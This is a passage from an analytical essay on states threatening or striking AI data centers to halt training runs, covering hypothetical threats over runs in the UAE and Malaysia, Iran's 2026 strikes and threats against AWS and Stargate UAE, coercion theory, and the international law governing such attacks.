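A host state can also put pressure on its protector. In *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, Lieberman describes how Iran reportedly threatened Gulf states in 2026 to restrain the United States and Israel. This was a wartime aim, unrelated to stopping an AI training run.

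### Two hypothetical threats

In one hypothetical case, the first stage of Stargate UAE is operating and an American developer is training a frontier model there. China threatens to destroy the site unless the training run ends within a week. In a second hypothetical case, the United States makes the same threat over a Chinese developer's training run in Malaysia.

The second example takes its details from a real project. In March 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install the 36,000 chips, and that Aolani would buy the machines.

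| Addressee | Hypothetical 1: China threatens an American run in Abu Dhabi | Hypothetical 2: the United States threatens a Chinese run in Malaysia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Can stop in minutes and resume in the United States; would lose rented capacity | Can stop in minutes and take the weights to China, where it may have fewer good chips; would lose rented capacity |
| Operator or owner | The operator can lock the developer out; G42 would probably lose the building | Aolani can lock the developer out; it would lose chips worth up to $2.5 billion |
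| Host state | Can cut the power the same day; would anger the country that licenses its chips | Can tell operators to drop a customer within days; would lose Chinese business |
| Home state | Washington can order a stop, but would be yielding to its main rival | Beijing can order a stop, but would be yielding to its main rival |

The UAE easily passes Pearlman and Atzili's test of strength, but obeying China would mean defying the United States, on which the campus depends for chips. A Chinese threat would have to outweigh that dependence. The UAE faced a milder version of this choice in 2024, when, according to The Decoder, the American government made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips and secure Microsoft's investment.

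It would be easier for Abu Dhabi to quietly ask the developer to move the run. That would meet the demand on the UAE and probably save the campus. But the same run would then continue in Texas, and China could stop it there only by threatening the United States directly. If Beijing is prepared to do that, it has little reason to start with Abu Dhabi; otherwise, threatening Abu Dhabi would at most delay the run.

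In Malaysia, the strike would mainly harm bystanders. Aolani said in March that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, so the ByteDance cluster would be worth about 25 times as much as its existing hardware. Losing the cluster could ruin Aolani, while ByteDance would lose one supplier. Beijing would lose no territory and probably few citizens.

Washington also has less need of a missile threat in Malaysia. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion compared with China's RM38 billion, and Mustaffa reports that the ministry promised not to let the country become a channel for evading export controls. Threatening to bomb a government that is already cooperating would risk that cooperation. The threat would make more sense if Malaysia refused to act, but a refusal would probably mean that Malaysia highly valued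 the project or its relations with China, and might resist a military threat too.

### When the run moves

A developer that loses its machines in Malaysia can continue training in Indonesia, whereas an armed group that Egypt kept away from the Gaza border could not easily attack Israel from so far away. A trillion-parameter model, saved with the extra values needed to resume training, takes up roughly 12 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under three hours. If the threatening state then turns to Indonesia, it has to start over with a different government and operator.

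ByteDance has computing capacity abroad and has also sought more in China. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* cites a report that the company planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell them in China. The UAE is dividing its computing to protect it from attack. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the country is replacing one ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. A developer with space at several of them could move its work without changing countries.

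The largest training runs are harder to move. A run that uses 100,000 chips can only move to a site with a comparable number, and that site's owner has to stop or move whatever is already running there. Few such sites exist, and a new one takes about two years to build. One host's compliance could therefore delay a frontier run by many months if the developer has no other large cluster, but it might delay a run that needs a few thousand chips by only a few days. A fleet of AI systems that do research mostly by running inference would be easier to divide among small sites than a large training run.

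Because the developer can move the run, the host can also protect itself without giving the threatening state what it wants. The host avoids a missile strike by evicting the developer, even if the run resumes elsewhere the next day.

### A promise with no single recipient

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's 2025 book on coercion, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count. Pauly attributes this poor record to coercers concentrating on making threats credible and neglecting to assure targets that complying will spare them punishment. He calls the conflict between the two an assurance dilemma, because steps that make punishment more believable can also make it look unavoidable.

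In the Abu Dhabi example, it is unclear who could accept China's assurance on behalf of the others. If China promises the UAE not to strike once the run stops, the Emiratis cannot guarantee that the developer will not restart it in Texas, and China may strike the campus anyway if it treats the restart as defiance. If China makes the promise to Washington instead, the Emiratis have to hope that Washington values a campus it does not own as much as they do. The developer can promise to stop its own run but cannot make commitments for the campus's other tenants. All these parties would have to accept the arrangement and trust one another to keep to it.

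Pauly gives three reasons why a target may doubt an assurance, and all of them apply here. First, the coercer may have other demands. China, for example, might next ask for an end to all American training in the Gulf. Second, other coercers may strike even if the target complies. Iran has named the Abu Dhabi project as a target, and meeting China's demands would not satisfy Iran. Third, complying can reveal information. A developer that halts a secret run on demand confirms that the run existed, which may invite further demands.

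He also describes remedies. Before Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, the United States and Britain showed it intelligence about its black-market suppliers, so Libya knew a confession would reveal little. A state threatening a data center could similarly show the host what it knows about the run, though doing so might expose its spies. Restraining other coercers is harder, because China does not control Iran. Libya's later history is also discouraging, because American and British air power helped overthrow its leader eight years after the deal.

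In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. No state has yet built such a reputation by sparing a data center after a developer stopped a run. The American deal with G42 was simpler because Washington demanded that G42 sell some shares and itself controlled the chip licenses G42 would get in return.

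### Several parties who can each halt the run

Having several addressees could also help the threatening state, because any party that controls something the run depends on can interrupt it. The state can threaten all of them publicly and wait for the most frightened to give in, which might be a landlord with billions of dollars in one building or a government worried about its power grid. If four parties each had an independent 30 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

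This also makes the threat less dependent on good intelligence about who is in charge. If a developer hides behind a shell company, the operator can still lock it out, and if the operator refuses, the host can still cut the power. Malaysia's action is consistent with this, since the ministry worked through data center operators and did not need Alibaba's or ByteDance's consent.

But the four decisions are not independent. Each party would prefer that another one take the loss from stopping, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the simplest version, everyone is equally exposed, nobody can communicate, and a party that acts loses a fifth of what it would lose in the strike. The chance that nobody acts is 4 percent with two parties and about 12 percent with four, because each relies more on the others. Real companies and governments can talk to each other, which should help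 them coordinate. But communication also lets a home state offer an operator compensation for staying open, or threaten a host with the loss of its chips if it closes the site.

The argument is also stronger for stopping a run at one site than for stopping a whole project. One party is enough to interrupt a run in a particular building, but the run stays stopped only if nobody with enough chips restarts it elsewhere. Having several addressees therefore helps most when a run is so large that it fits in only a few places. Most such places today are in the United States, where an American developer's host state is also its home state, so there is one government to address instead of two.

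## What happened when Iran threatened and struck American-owned data centers in the Gulf?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Their attack killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior officials, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The same day, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American bases, and it soon hit airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division.

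### The strikes of March 1

Drones directly hit the two data centers in the UAE, and a drone that landed near the third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to an AWS statement quoted in *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026). In an early notice, reproduced in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS said only that "objects" had struck one UAE data center at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time and started a fire. AWS did not blame drones until a later post, which w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) dates to the afternoon of March 2, Pacific time.

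The timestamp in AWS's notice, 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, is 4:30 in the afternoon in the UAE. Several later accounts place the attack before dawn, and some of their writers may have mistaken the timestamp for local time. But the notice covers only one building, and drones could have reached the other one earlier.

In a Telegram post reported by Kahn, the Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility to find out how far such sites were helping enemy forces and spies. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. By AWS's account, though, the Bahrain facility was the one site the drone did not hit. If Fars gave the real motive, Iran presumably did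 not know what the facility was used for when it attacked.

It is still unclear whether the US military was using these data centers. CSIS wrote that Amazon's infrastructure in the region was processing American targeting data, which could be right but has not been publicly confirmed. Dennis Murphy, a doctoral candidate who studies technology and international security, points out in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* that Washington requires cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases. Moving the data to Amazon's Gulf sites would take special authorization, and researchers at Just Security, a law and policy website, knew of none. Kahn reports that AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim.

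### How long the services stayed down

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and networking, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This design depends on zones rarely failing together. The March 1 strikes hit two of the three zones in the UAE and left one zone in Bahrain without power. The Record counted roughly 60 disrupted AWS services. Banking, ride-hailing and payment systems across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), the software company's incident log for its customers, recorded that most of the underlying AWS services in the UAE were still offline on March 3. Chan found little effect outside the region.

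The outlook for the sites worsened over the following months. On March 3 AWS said its recovery work in the UAE was making progress, though it had already warned that recovery would "be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, taking the whole region offline. On April 30 AWS confirmed that neither region could support customers' applications. It had stopped billing and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

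Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that on September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS kept working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. According to AWS, most had restarted their operations in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Only customers that had kept their sole copy of data at the damaged sites lost it permanently.

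### A list, a deadline and a video

Iran's best-known threats against technology companies came after the first strikes. On March 11, the IRGC-linked news agency Tasnim published a list headed "Iran's New Targets". It covered about 30 locations belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, which Tasnim called "enemy technology infrastructure" (Desmarais, 2026). CSIS counted 29 facilities, including offices as well as data centers, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Tasnim justified the list by saying that Iran's legitimate targets widened as the war did (quoted in Adnkronos, *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs*, 2026). It did not tell the companies how to get off the list.

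On the same day, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to a Jerusalem Post report cited by Murphy. It is not clear whether Tasnim was responding to that strike, but Iran did have its own grievance over an attack on a data center. Analysts at the British defense institute RUSI also mention physical and cyber attacks by the United States and Israel on Iranian digital infrastructure.

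The warning of March 31 was more specific. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) lists all 18 companies it named, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle, Boeing, Tesla, JP Morgan and the Emirati firm G42. The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of helping to select and track the people the United States and Israel were killing. It said it would strike one facility of a listed company "for every assassination in Iran", starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1. It told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer of them to evacuate. Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) traces the statement to Sepah News, the IRGC's own outlet.

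On April 1 Bahrain's interior ministry said an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility, but did not name the company. The Financial Times reported the same day that a strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain, and the failure of a second AWS zone that month supports the report. Amazon was on Tasnim's list but not among the 18 companies the IRGC had warned the day before, so it is unclear whether the strike carried out that warning.

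On April 2 Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Dubai government's media office called this "fake news". A day later it confirmed that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, without injuring anyone, as w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports. The confirmed damage is far less than Iran claimed. Bahrain's ministry reported another fire on April 5, again without naming the owner, and w.media could not establish whether this was a separate attack.

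In the April 3 video about Stargate UAE, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, spokesman for Iran's Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters, responds to President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants. He says that if the United States bombed them, Iran would destroy Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, along with "all similar companies in the region that have American shareholders". The video then shows satellite images of the Stargate site.

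Zolfaghari's criterion was who owned a company's shares, so a company could meet it without having an American headquarters, serving the US military or training an AI model. G42 meets it because Microsoft and Silver Lake own stakes. bne IntelliNews instead attributes G42's place on the March 31 list to Tehran's suspicion that the UAE was sharing intelligence with the United States and Israel. Both explanations may be right. Control by the Emirati ruling family did not keep G42 off the list, and American investment gave Iran another reason to include it.

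The criterion is too broad to be a literal plan. It would cover Alibaba, a Chinese company that has a growing presence in the region and trades in New York, and Iran is very unlikely to have meant to threaten Chinese companies. More likely, it wanted a description broad enough to cover any target it later chose.

### After the ceasefire

Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 8, with Pakistan as mediator, and Washington later extended it indefinitely. There seems to be no report of an Iranian strike on the Stargate campus before or after April 8. Despite the ceasefire, American forces bombed Iran on May 7, fighting resumed on July 8, and American forces struck again in September.

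Iran continued to draw attention to the Gulf's computing infrastructure on April 22, when its Tasnim news agency published an article about the undersea cables and data centers on the southern side of the Gulf. Iran International interpreted the article as a map of pressure points. In September The Jerusalem Post relayed a claim from one unnamed American source that US strikes that week were a response to Iranian attacks on communications cables. The evidence is weak, but if the claim is true, Iran had by then attacked cables and not just hinted that it might.

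The next explicit threats came from Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. On October 12, Express News' *جنگ دوبارہ چھڑی تو خلیج میں امریکی ڈیٹا سینٹرز* (2026) reported an Iranian threat to destroy American data centers and AI facilities in the Gulf if the war restarted. The state outlet PressTV repeated the warning two days later in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026). Rezaei went further in a CNN interview at the end of November, promising the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if Trump resumed the war (Pleitgen, Salem and Otto, 2026, *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*). He was referring to data centers that American companies are still building, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

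| Threat | Addressee | Demand | Condition for attack | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 11: Tasnim's list | Seven American technology companies | None | None; Tasnim cited the widening war | The war continued; the next reported damage to a data center came on April 1 |
| March 31: IRGC warning | 18 companies, and through them Washington and Israel | Stop the assassinations | Any assassination, with attacks to begin after 8 p.m. on April 1 | Reported damage to Amazon in Bahrain on April 1; debris on an Oracle building in Dubai |
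| April 3: Stargate video | Washington | Do not bomb Iran's power plants | An American attack on the plants | Ceasefire on April 8; no reported strike on the campus |
| October: data centers and AI facilities | Washington | Do not restart the war | A new war | No reported strike; Rezaei issued a similar threat in November |
| November 30: Rezaei's CNN interview | Washington and American investors | Do not restart the war | A new American attack | Still open in early December |

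Iran never demanded in these threats that anyone stop computing. In the March 31 warning, it accused companies of helping to select targets, so it could have demanded that they stop serving the US military, but it only told their employees to leave. The American and Israeli governments, not the companies, had the power to end the assassinations. Iran was doing roughly the reverse of triadic coercion, threatening private property to make governments restrain themselves.

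### Deliberate, coercive or convenient?

In RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia consider it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE data centers deliberately, because data centers are large targets and Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely. They suggest three motives, which may have been combined. The strikes hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and they hit American technology companies, which are important to the US stock market. The strikes might also have disrupted military computing, or revealed whether the data centers hosted any. Finally, they made ordinary people feel the war's effects when their payments stopped working.

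The military motive is the weakest of these. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites, so it could not have expected much military benefit. They see the strikes mostly as a message to everyone who supported the American military effort. (Whether a suspicion of military use can make such a building a lawful target is a separate question.)

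In Anadolu Agency's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describes Iran as making the war more damaging for the United States and the Gulf states "to coerce them into ending their operations". He thinks Tehran did not distinguish between a cloud company's work for the Pentagon and its work for a bank in Dubai. This explanation fits the threats of March 31 and April 3, which tied attacks to possible US actions. It fits the March 1 strikes less well, because no known demand about the data centers preceded them. Those strikes could still have made the later threats more believable, whether or not Iran intended that.

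Iran's pressure on the host states is harder to separate from its pressure on Washington. Murphy suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its American ties. If Iran also wanted the UAE to restrain the United States, there is little sign that this worked. The UAE reportedly bombed an Iranian oil refinery around the time of the ceasefire.

Murphy also suggests that the data centers may simply have been "targets of opportunity or convenience". They are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, but he counts only four that struck data centers. By May 10 the UAE alone had shot down more than 2,800 missiles and drones, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. If Iran's military had considered cloud computing a decisive target, it would probably have hit more data centers, especially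 after Tasnim had listed 29 sites.

Murphy's explanation could hold even if the strikes were deliberate, as they probably were. AWS says it separates its zones "by a meaningful distance", yet drones hit two of its three UAE zones at the start of the war. Stray drones could have done that, but it would be quite a coincidence. Most plausibly, someone in the Iranian military chose Amazon's buildings, partly because they were American and partly because they were easy to hit, and they remained a minor target in a very large campaign. Jarnecki and Sylvia allow that the decision might have come from a junior commander. They think this matters little for the strategic effect. It does, however, affect how much can be inferred about Iranian strategy from the March 1 strikes. The official threats are better evidence of what the leadership wanted.

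### What the threats changed

The timing separates some effects of the strikes from those of the threats. AWS was advising customers in the Middle East to move to other regions by March 3, eight days before Tasnim published its list, so the move that followed was at first a response to damage. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* shows that AWS was still giving this advice in September, after the repairs had failed.

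Iran's threats most plausibly had an effect at Stargate UAE, which Iran named but apparently never hit. The UAE later decided to divide the campus among several hardened sites. But by then the Emiratis had seen the damage to Amazon's buildings, and it is hard to believe the video alone would have made them redesign a $30 billion project. They learned from the threat which site was in danger and took it seriously because of the earlier strikes.

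Any effect on the governments whose behavior Iran wanted to change is harder to find. The March 31 warning was meant to stop the assassinations, but the war itself stopped eight days later, for reasons that had little to do with data centers, so it is hard to tell whether the warning would have worked. The ceasefire makes the April 3 threat hard to judge for the same reason. Even if the United States had left every Iranian power plant alone, it would be impossible to tell whether the threat to Stargate was the reason, since the video also threatened Israel's power supply and Iran was blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which hurt the world economy far more than striking a data center could.

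Washington's later conduct suggests that the danger to data centers had little influence on its decisions. It bombed Iran again in May and September and kept up a naval blockade that Tehran considers an act of war. The threats may have made a return to full-scale war slightly less attractive, but outsiders would find that effect difficult to detect.

The strikes did make Iran's later threats more credible. In the textbook rule, they raised p, the probability that Iran would carry out a threat. Iranian state media understood this. PressTV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) publicized Amazon's permanent losses the day after the company admitted them. Rezaei's threats followed within a month.

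Rezaei's threat is weakest on C, the cost of the attack to the United States. He predicted a crisis worse than 1929. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, replies that Rezaei gave no evidence for this and that the American AI industry does not rely only on sites in the Middle East. Spending figures support this reply. Stargate UAE's entire $30 billion budget is less than a seventh of the $220 billion that Amazon alone has committed to capital spending in 2026, mostly for infrastructure. Losing the campus would be expensive for its owners and lenders, but it could cause a crash only if investors panicked about something larger. The threat also did not frighten some of the Americans it was aimed at. Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, collected joking posts from people who wanted Rezaei to start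 with the data centers near their homes.

### No training run to stop

Landymore also notes that the sites Iran hit were not AI data centers. Rezaei seemed to accept the distinction when he told CNN that "this time" Iran would target AI data centers as well. Stargate UAE was intended for AI but was still under construction when Zolfaghari threatened it. No developer is known to have been training a frontier model at any of these sites, and Iran expressed no concern about what such a model might do.

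Iran made no demand before the March 1 strikes, so Amazon could not have saved its buildings by ending a computation. After the March 31 warning, a listed company could have shut down all its machines in the Gulf and still been on the list. The episode therefore provides no evidence about whether a developer, an operator or a host state would comply with a narrow demand about computing, or whether the threatening state would keep its promise if they did.

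The evidence about physical damage is more useful. A few drones put a cloud region out of service for more than six months, even though it was designed with several separate zones. A state could probably interrupt a training run at a single site for a long time. Amazon's customers moved easily, but that is a poor guide to how a frontier developer would cope, because a customer such as a bank needs far fewer machines to restart.

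The periods between rounds of fighting come closest to the conditions of a peacetime threat. By then Iran had shown that it was able and willing to hit data centers, and it kept threatening them. Yet Markovic's September account mentions no strike on Amazon's sites after April, despite the American bombing in May and the renewed fighting in July. Perhaps Iran was reserving such attacks for a full-scale war, as Rezaei's conditions suggest, or preferred the leverage it had in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran may also have had little to gain by hitting the sites again, because Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline and its UAE region was badly damaged.

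## Whose country has been attacked, and what can the owner claim?

In April 2026, the Iranian military spokesman Zolfaghari threatened companies with American shareholders, defining his targets by ownership. International law starts instead from territory. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. A missile that hits an American-owned data center in Abu Dhabi is therefore a use of force against the UAE, even if the attacker only wanted to hurt Americans.

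As Kudrin (2026) points out in *The U.S.-Iran War*, even a missile aimed at a US military base in a Gulf state is a strike on that state's territory, and host governments condemned such attacks as violations of their own sovereignty.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use. Lawyers generally treat a threat as unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, so a state that announces it will bomb a data center may breach the Charter before using any force. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council, which China and the United States can each veto, and self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The host state can close a data center on its own soil without relying on either exception.

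It is hard to justify force against a training run as self-defence under Article 51. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a run that might produce a dangerous model in a few months, which somebody might then misuse, is far from an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war, but states would first have to change the law, or at least how they interpret it.

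### Ownership and the flag

Washington might argue that an attack on an American company's building is also an attack on the United States. The closest ruling on that argument concerns ships. During the Iran-Iraq War, missiles and mines damaged many merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and April 1988, and Washington told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense. Iran sued, and in *Oil Platforms* (2003) the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Iran had carried out an armed attack on the United States.

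One incident the United States listed involved the Texaco Caribbean, an American-owned tanker that struck a mine in August 1987. The Court said in one sentence of paragraph 64 that the tanker, "whatever its ownership, was not flying a United States flag", so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. The Court made the same distinction in paragraph 72, on the 1988 strikes, when it looked for new attacks on US-flagged vessels, "as distinct from United States-owned vessels", and found only the mining of an American warship. By contrast, it examined in detail a missile strike on the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag.

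Ships are registered under a flag because no state has territory on the high seas, and registration makes one state responsible for the ship. A building already has a responsible state, the one it stands in. If American ownership was not enough to make an attack on a ship an attack on the United States, it is hard to see why it should be enough on land, where another state is plainly the victim. The analogy is imperfect, since the Court gave almost no reasons and its words "in itself" leave room for other facts to matter. Also, a shipowner who chooses a foreign flag arguably gives up some protection from home, while a company that chooses to build in Abu Dhabi has no option to register the building as American soil.

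One fact that could matter is who uses the building. The Court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defense, so a data hall that American forces run on their own base would be in a different position from Amazon's. Another is the attacker's aim. The Court noted that the missile that hit the Sea Isle City could not have been aimed at that particular ship. Iran's threats in 2026 named American companies, which would make aim easier to prove, but Washington would still have to show an attack on the United States itself. (Some governments also claim a right to use force to protect their citizens abroad. That claim is disputed, and it is about rescuing people more than avenging buildings.)

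The host state can solve this problem for Washington by asking for help. Collective self-defense allows one state to use force on behalf of another that has suffered an armed attack, but the Court held that the state that regards itself as the victim must request it. If China destroyed Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi could make such a request, and the United States could then lawfully respond with necessary and proportionate force. If Abu Dhabi preferred to let the crisis die down, Washington would have only the weak argument from ownership. G42's possible move to the United States would change little, because the campus would still be in the UAE.

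The Court also reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A missile strike that wrecked a data center campus would almost certainly qualify, but covertly corrupting a training run probably would not. A state that stays on the lowest step of MAIM's escalation ladder may still break the law, but it gives the host and its allies less legal ground to respond with force.

The Oil Platforms judgment would make it hard for an attacker to plead self-defense, because the attacking state has to prove its case. The judges found the American satellite images unclear and a Kuwaiti officer's testimony, given ten years after the event, unreliable. They gave little weight to published reports whose original sources they could not identify. They also held that the test of necessity is strict and objective, with no "measure of discretion" for the state using force. Under this standard,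 a state that bombed a data center would have to show what the chips had been computing, which even the operator often does not know.

### What a neutral host has to prevent

A host state that wants to stay out of a war between other states has extra duties. The law of neutrality, much of it in the Hague Conventions of 1907, makes neutral territory inviolable. In return, the neutral state must not take part in the war and must stop the warring states from using its territory for military operations. The Gulf states never joined these conventions, but Kudrin notes that many scholars think the rules bind all states as customary law.

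In 2026 the UAE tried to meet these duties by declaring that it would not let anyone use its territory, waters or airspace for hostile action against Iran, and that it would give no logistical support. Kudrin doubts that a state with permanent American bases can keep such a promise. The bases are older than the war, but this does not help, because the rules also forbid a belligerent to use an installation it set up on neutral soil in peacetime for military purposes.

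The law is less clear on commercial computing. Under the 1907 rules for the closest technology of the time, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using privately owned telegraph and telephone lines, provided it treats both sides alike. A cloud company that carries an army's email fits that rule well. But a company whose machines pick out targets for the army is doing part of the army's work, and its data center is more like the military installations that a neutral state must not allow. No court seems to have decided how to separate the two cases.

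If the host fails in its duty, the other belligerent may have a limited right to use force itself. Kudrin quotes a manual on air and missile warfare under which the violation must be serious, there must be no feasible and timely alternative, and the force must be no more than necessary to end the violation. Even this right may be out of date, since the British military manual treats the UN Charter as having largely replaced the old law of neutrality. Iran would have had trouble meeting the conditions in any case, because nobody has publicly shown that Amazon's sites were doing military work, and Iran is not known to have asked the UAE to stop any such work.

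Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act shares the blame if it knew the circumstances. Kudrin explains that this requires actual knowledge and a meaningful contribution. A host government that doesn't know what its data centers are computing is therefore fairly safe from the charge. If Malaysia passes its proposed monitoring law, it will know more and could find it harder to claim ignorance.

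*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armies may come to depend on data centers scattered across neutral countries. An enemy might then feel compelled to strike far from the fighting, and so widen the war.

None of these wartime duties applies to a host in peacetime. The nearest equivalent comes from the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel case, which held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Training a large model does not currently violate any other state's rights, so China would have no legal complaint against the UAE for hosting an American training run in Abu Dhabi, even if it strongly objected to the run.

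### When an army may attack a data center

The law of war is a separate body of rules that governs what armies may hit once fighting has begun. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so an illegal war can include attacks on lawful targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the March 2026 strikes, explains that these rules applied to Iran even though the UAE and Bahrain had not joined the war, because Iran started an armed conflict with each country by bombarding it.

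The law of war divides objects into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. A data center is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For an ordinary commercial building, the important words are "use", meaning what armed forces do with it now, and "purpose", meaning what they will do with it later.

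A data center would pass the first part of the test if it processed intelligence, supported operational planning or ran military AI, but not if it only stored personnel files on park rangers. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough either. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies, but an enemy may attack a building only if that building itself serves the military. Iran ignored this requirement when it warned 18 companies on March 31.

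Just Security considers the second part the more demanding one. An attack whose benefits are only potential or hypothetical does not give an army a definite advantage, so a data center does not qualify merely because someone once trained a military model there. Suppose an army uses a language model that a company trained in Abu Dhabi last year. The army already has the weights on its own machines and would keep using them if the Abu Dhabi site were destroyed. But if engineers at the site were still updating the model for the army, or had firm plans to, destroying the site would slow the army down, and the site could qualify.

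A site that passes the test is a military objective even if there is spare capacity elsewhere. If an army keeps copies of its data in three buildings, each is a military objective, but the attacker gains less by destroying one of them. This smaller gain matters under the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military gain.

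An attacker that is unsure whether a building is military must presume it is civilian, and must find out before attacking. The Fars News Agency said Iran carried out the strike in Bahrain to learn what the facility was doing for Iran's enemies. If true, that explanation would therefore be close to an admission that the strike was illegal. Some uncertainty is tolerable, and Just Security suggests weighing the degree of doubt against the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do to civilians.

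Cloud computing makes that judgment unusually difficult. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, explains that providers move work between sites as demand changes, and that outsiders cannot see which site is processing what. An attacker's correct judgment about a building could therefore be out of date within a day.

Lawyers disagree most about data centers with both military and civilian customers. On the prevailing view, any qualifying military use makes the whole building a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker may then ignore the civilian servers when judging proportionality. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, and would also have the attacker consider narrower methods, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that a physical attack on a mixed data center may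 be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot single out the military servers. They consider Iran's strikes likely war crimes. Their reading would protect a lot of civilian computing, but it would also let an army shelter its targeting software by renting space beside a hospital's records. This is presumably why they insist that states keep military and civilian computing apart.

Just Security reaches no conclusion on whether the strikes on Amazon's sites were lawful. They were unlawful if nobody was using the sites for military purposes and nobody was almost certain to do so later. If CSIS is right about the American targeting data, some of the buildings may have been lawful targets, though Iran would still have needed good grounds for believing so when it launched the drones.

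### A civilian training run in peacetime

Even if a data center passes the military objective test, a state at peace may not bomb it without a justification under the UN Charter. The same rule protects even another state's barracks. The first missile would also start an armed conflict with the host state, which would bring the law of war into force between them. A state that carried out a MAIM threat would therefore have to comply with both the Charter and the law of war.

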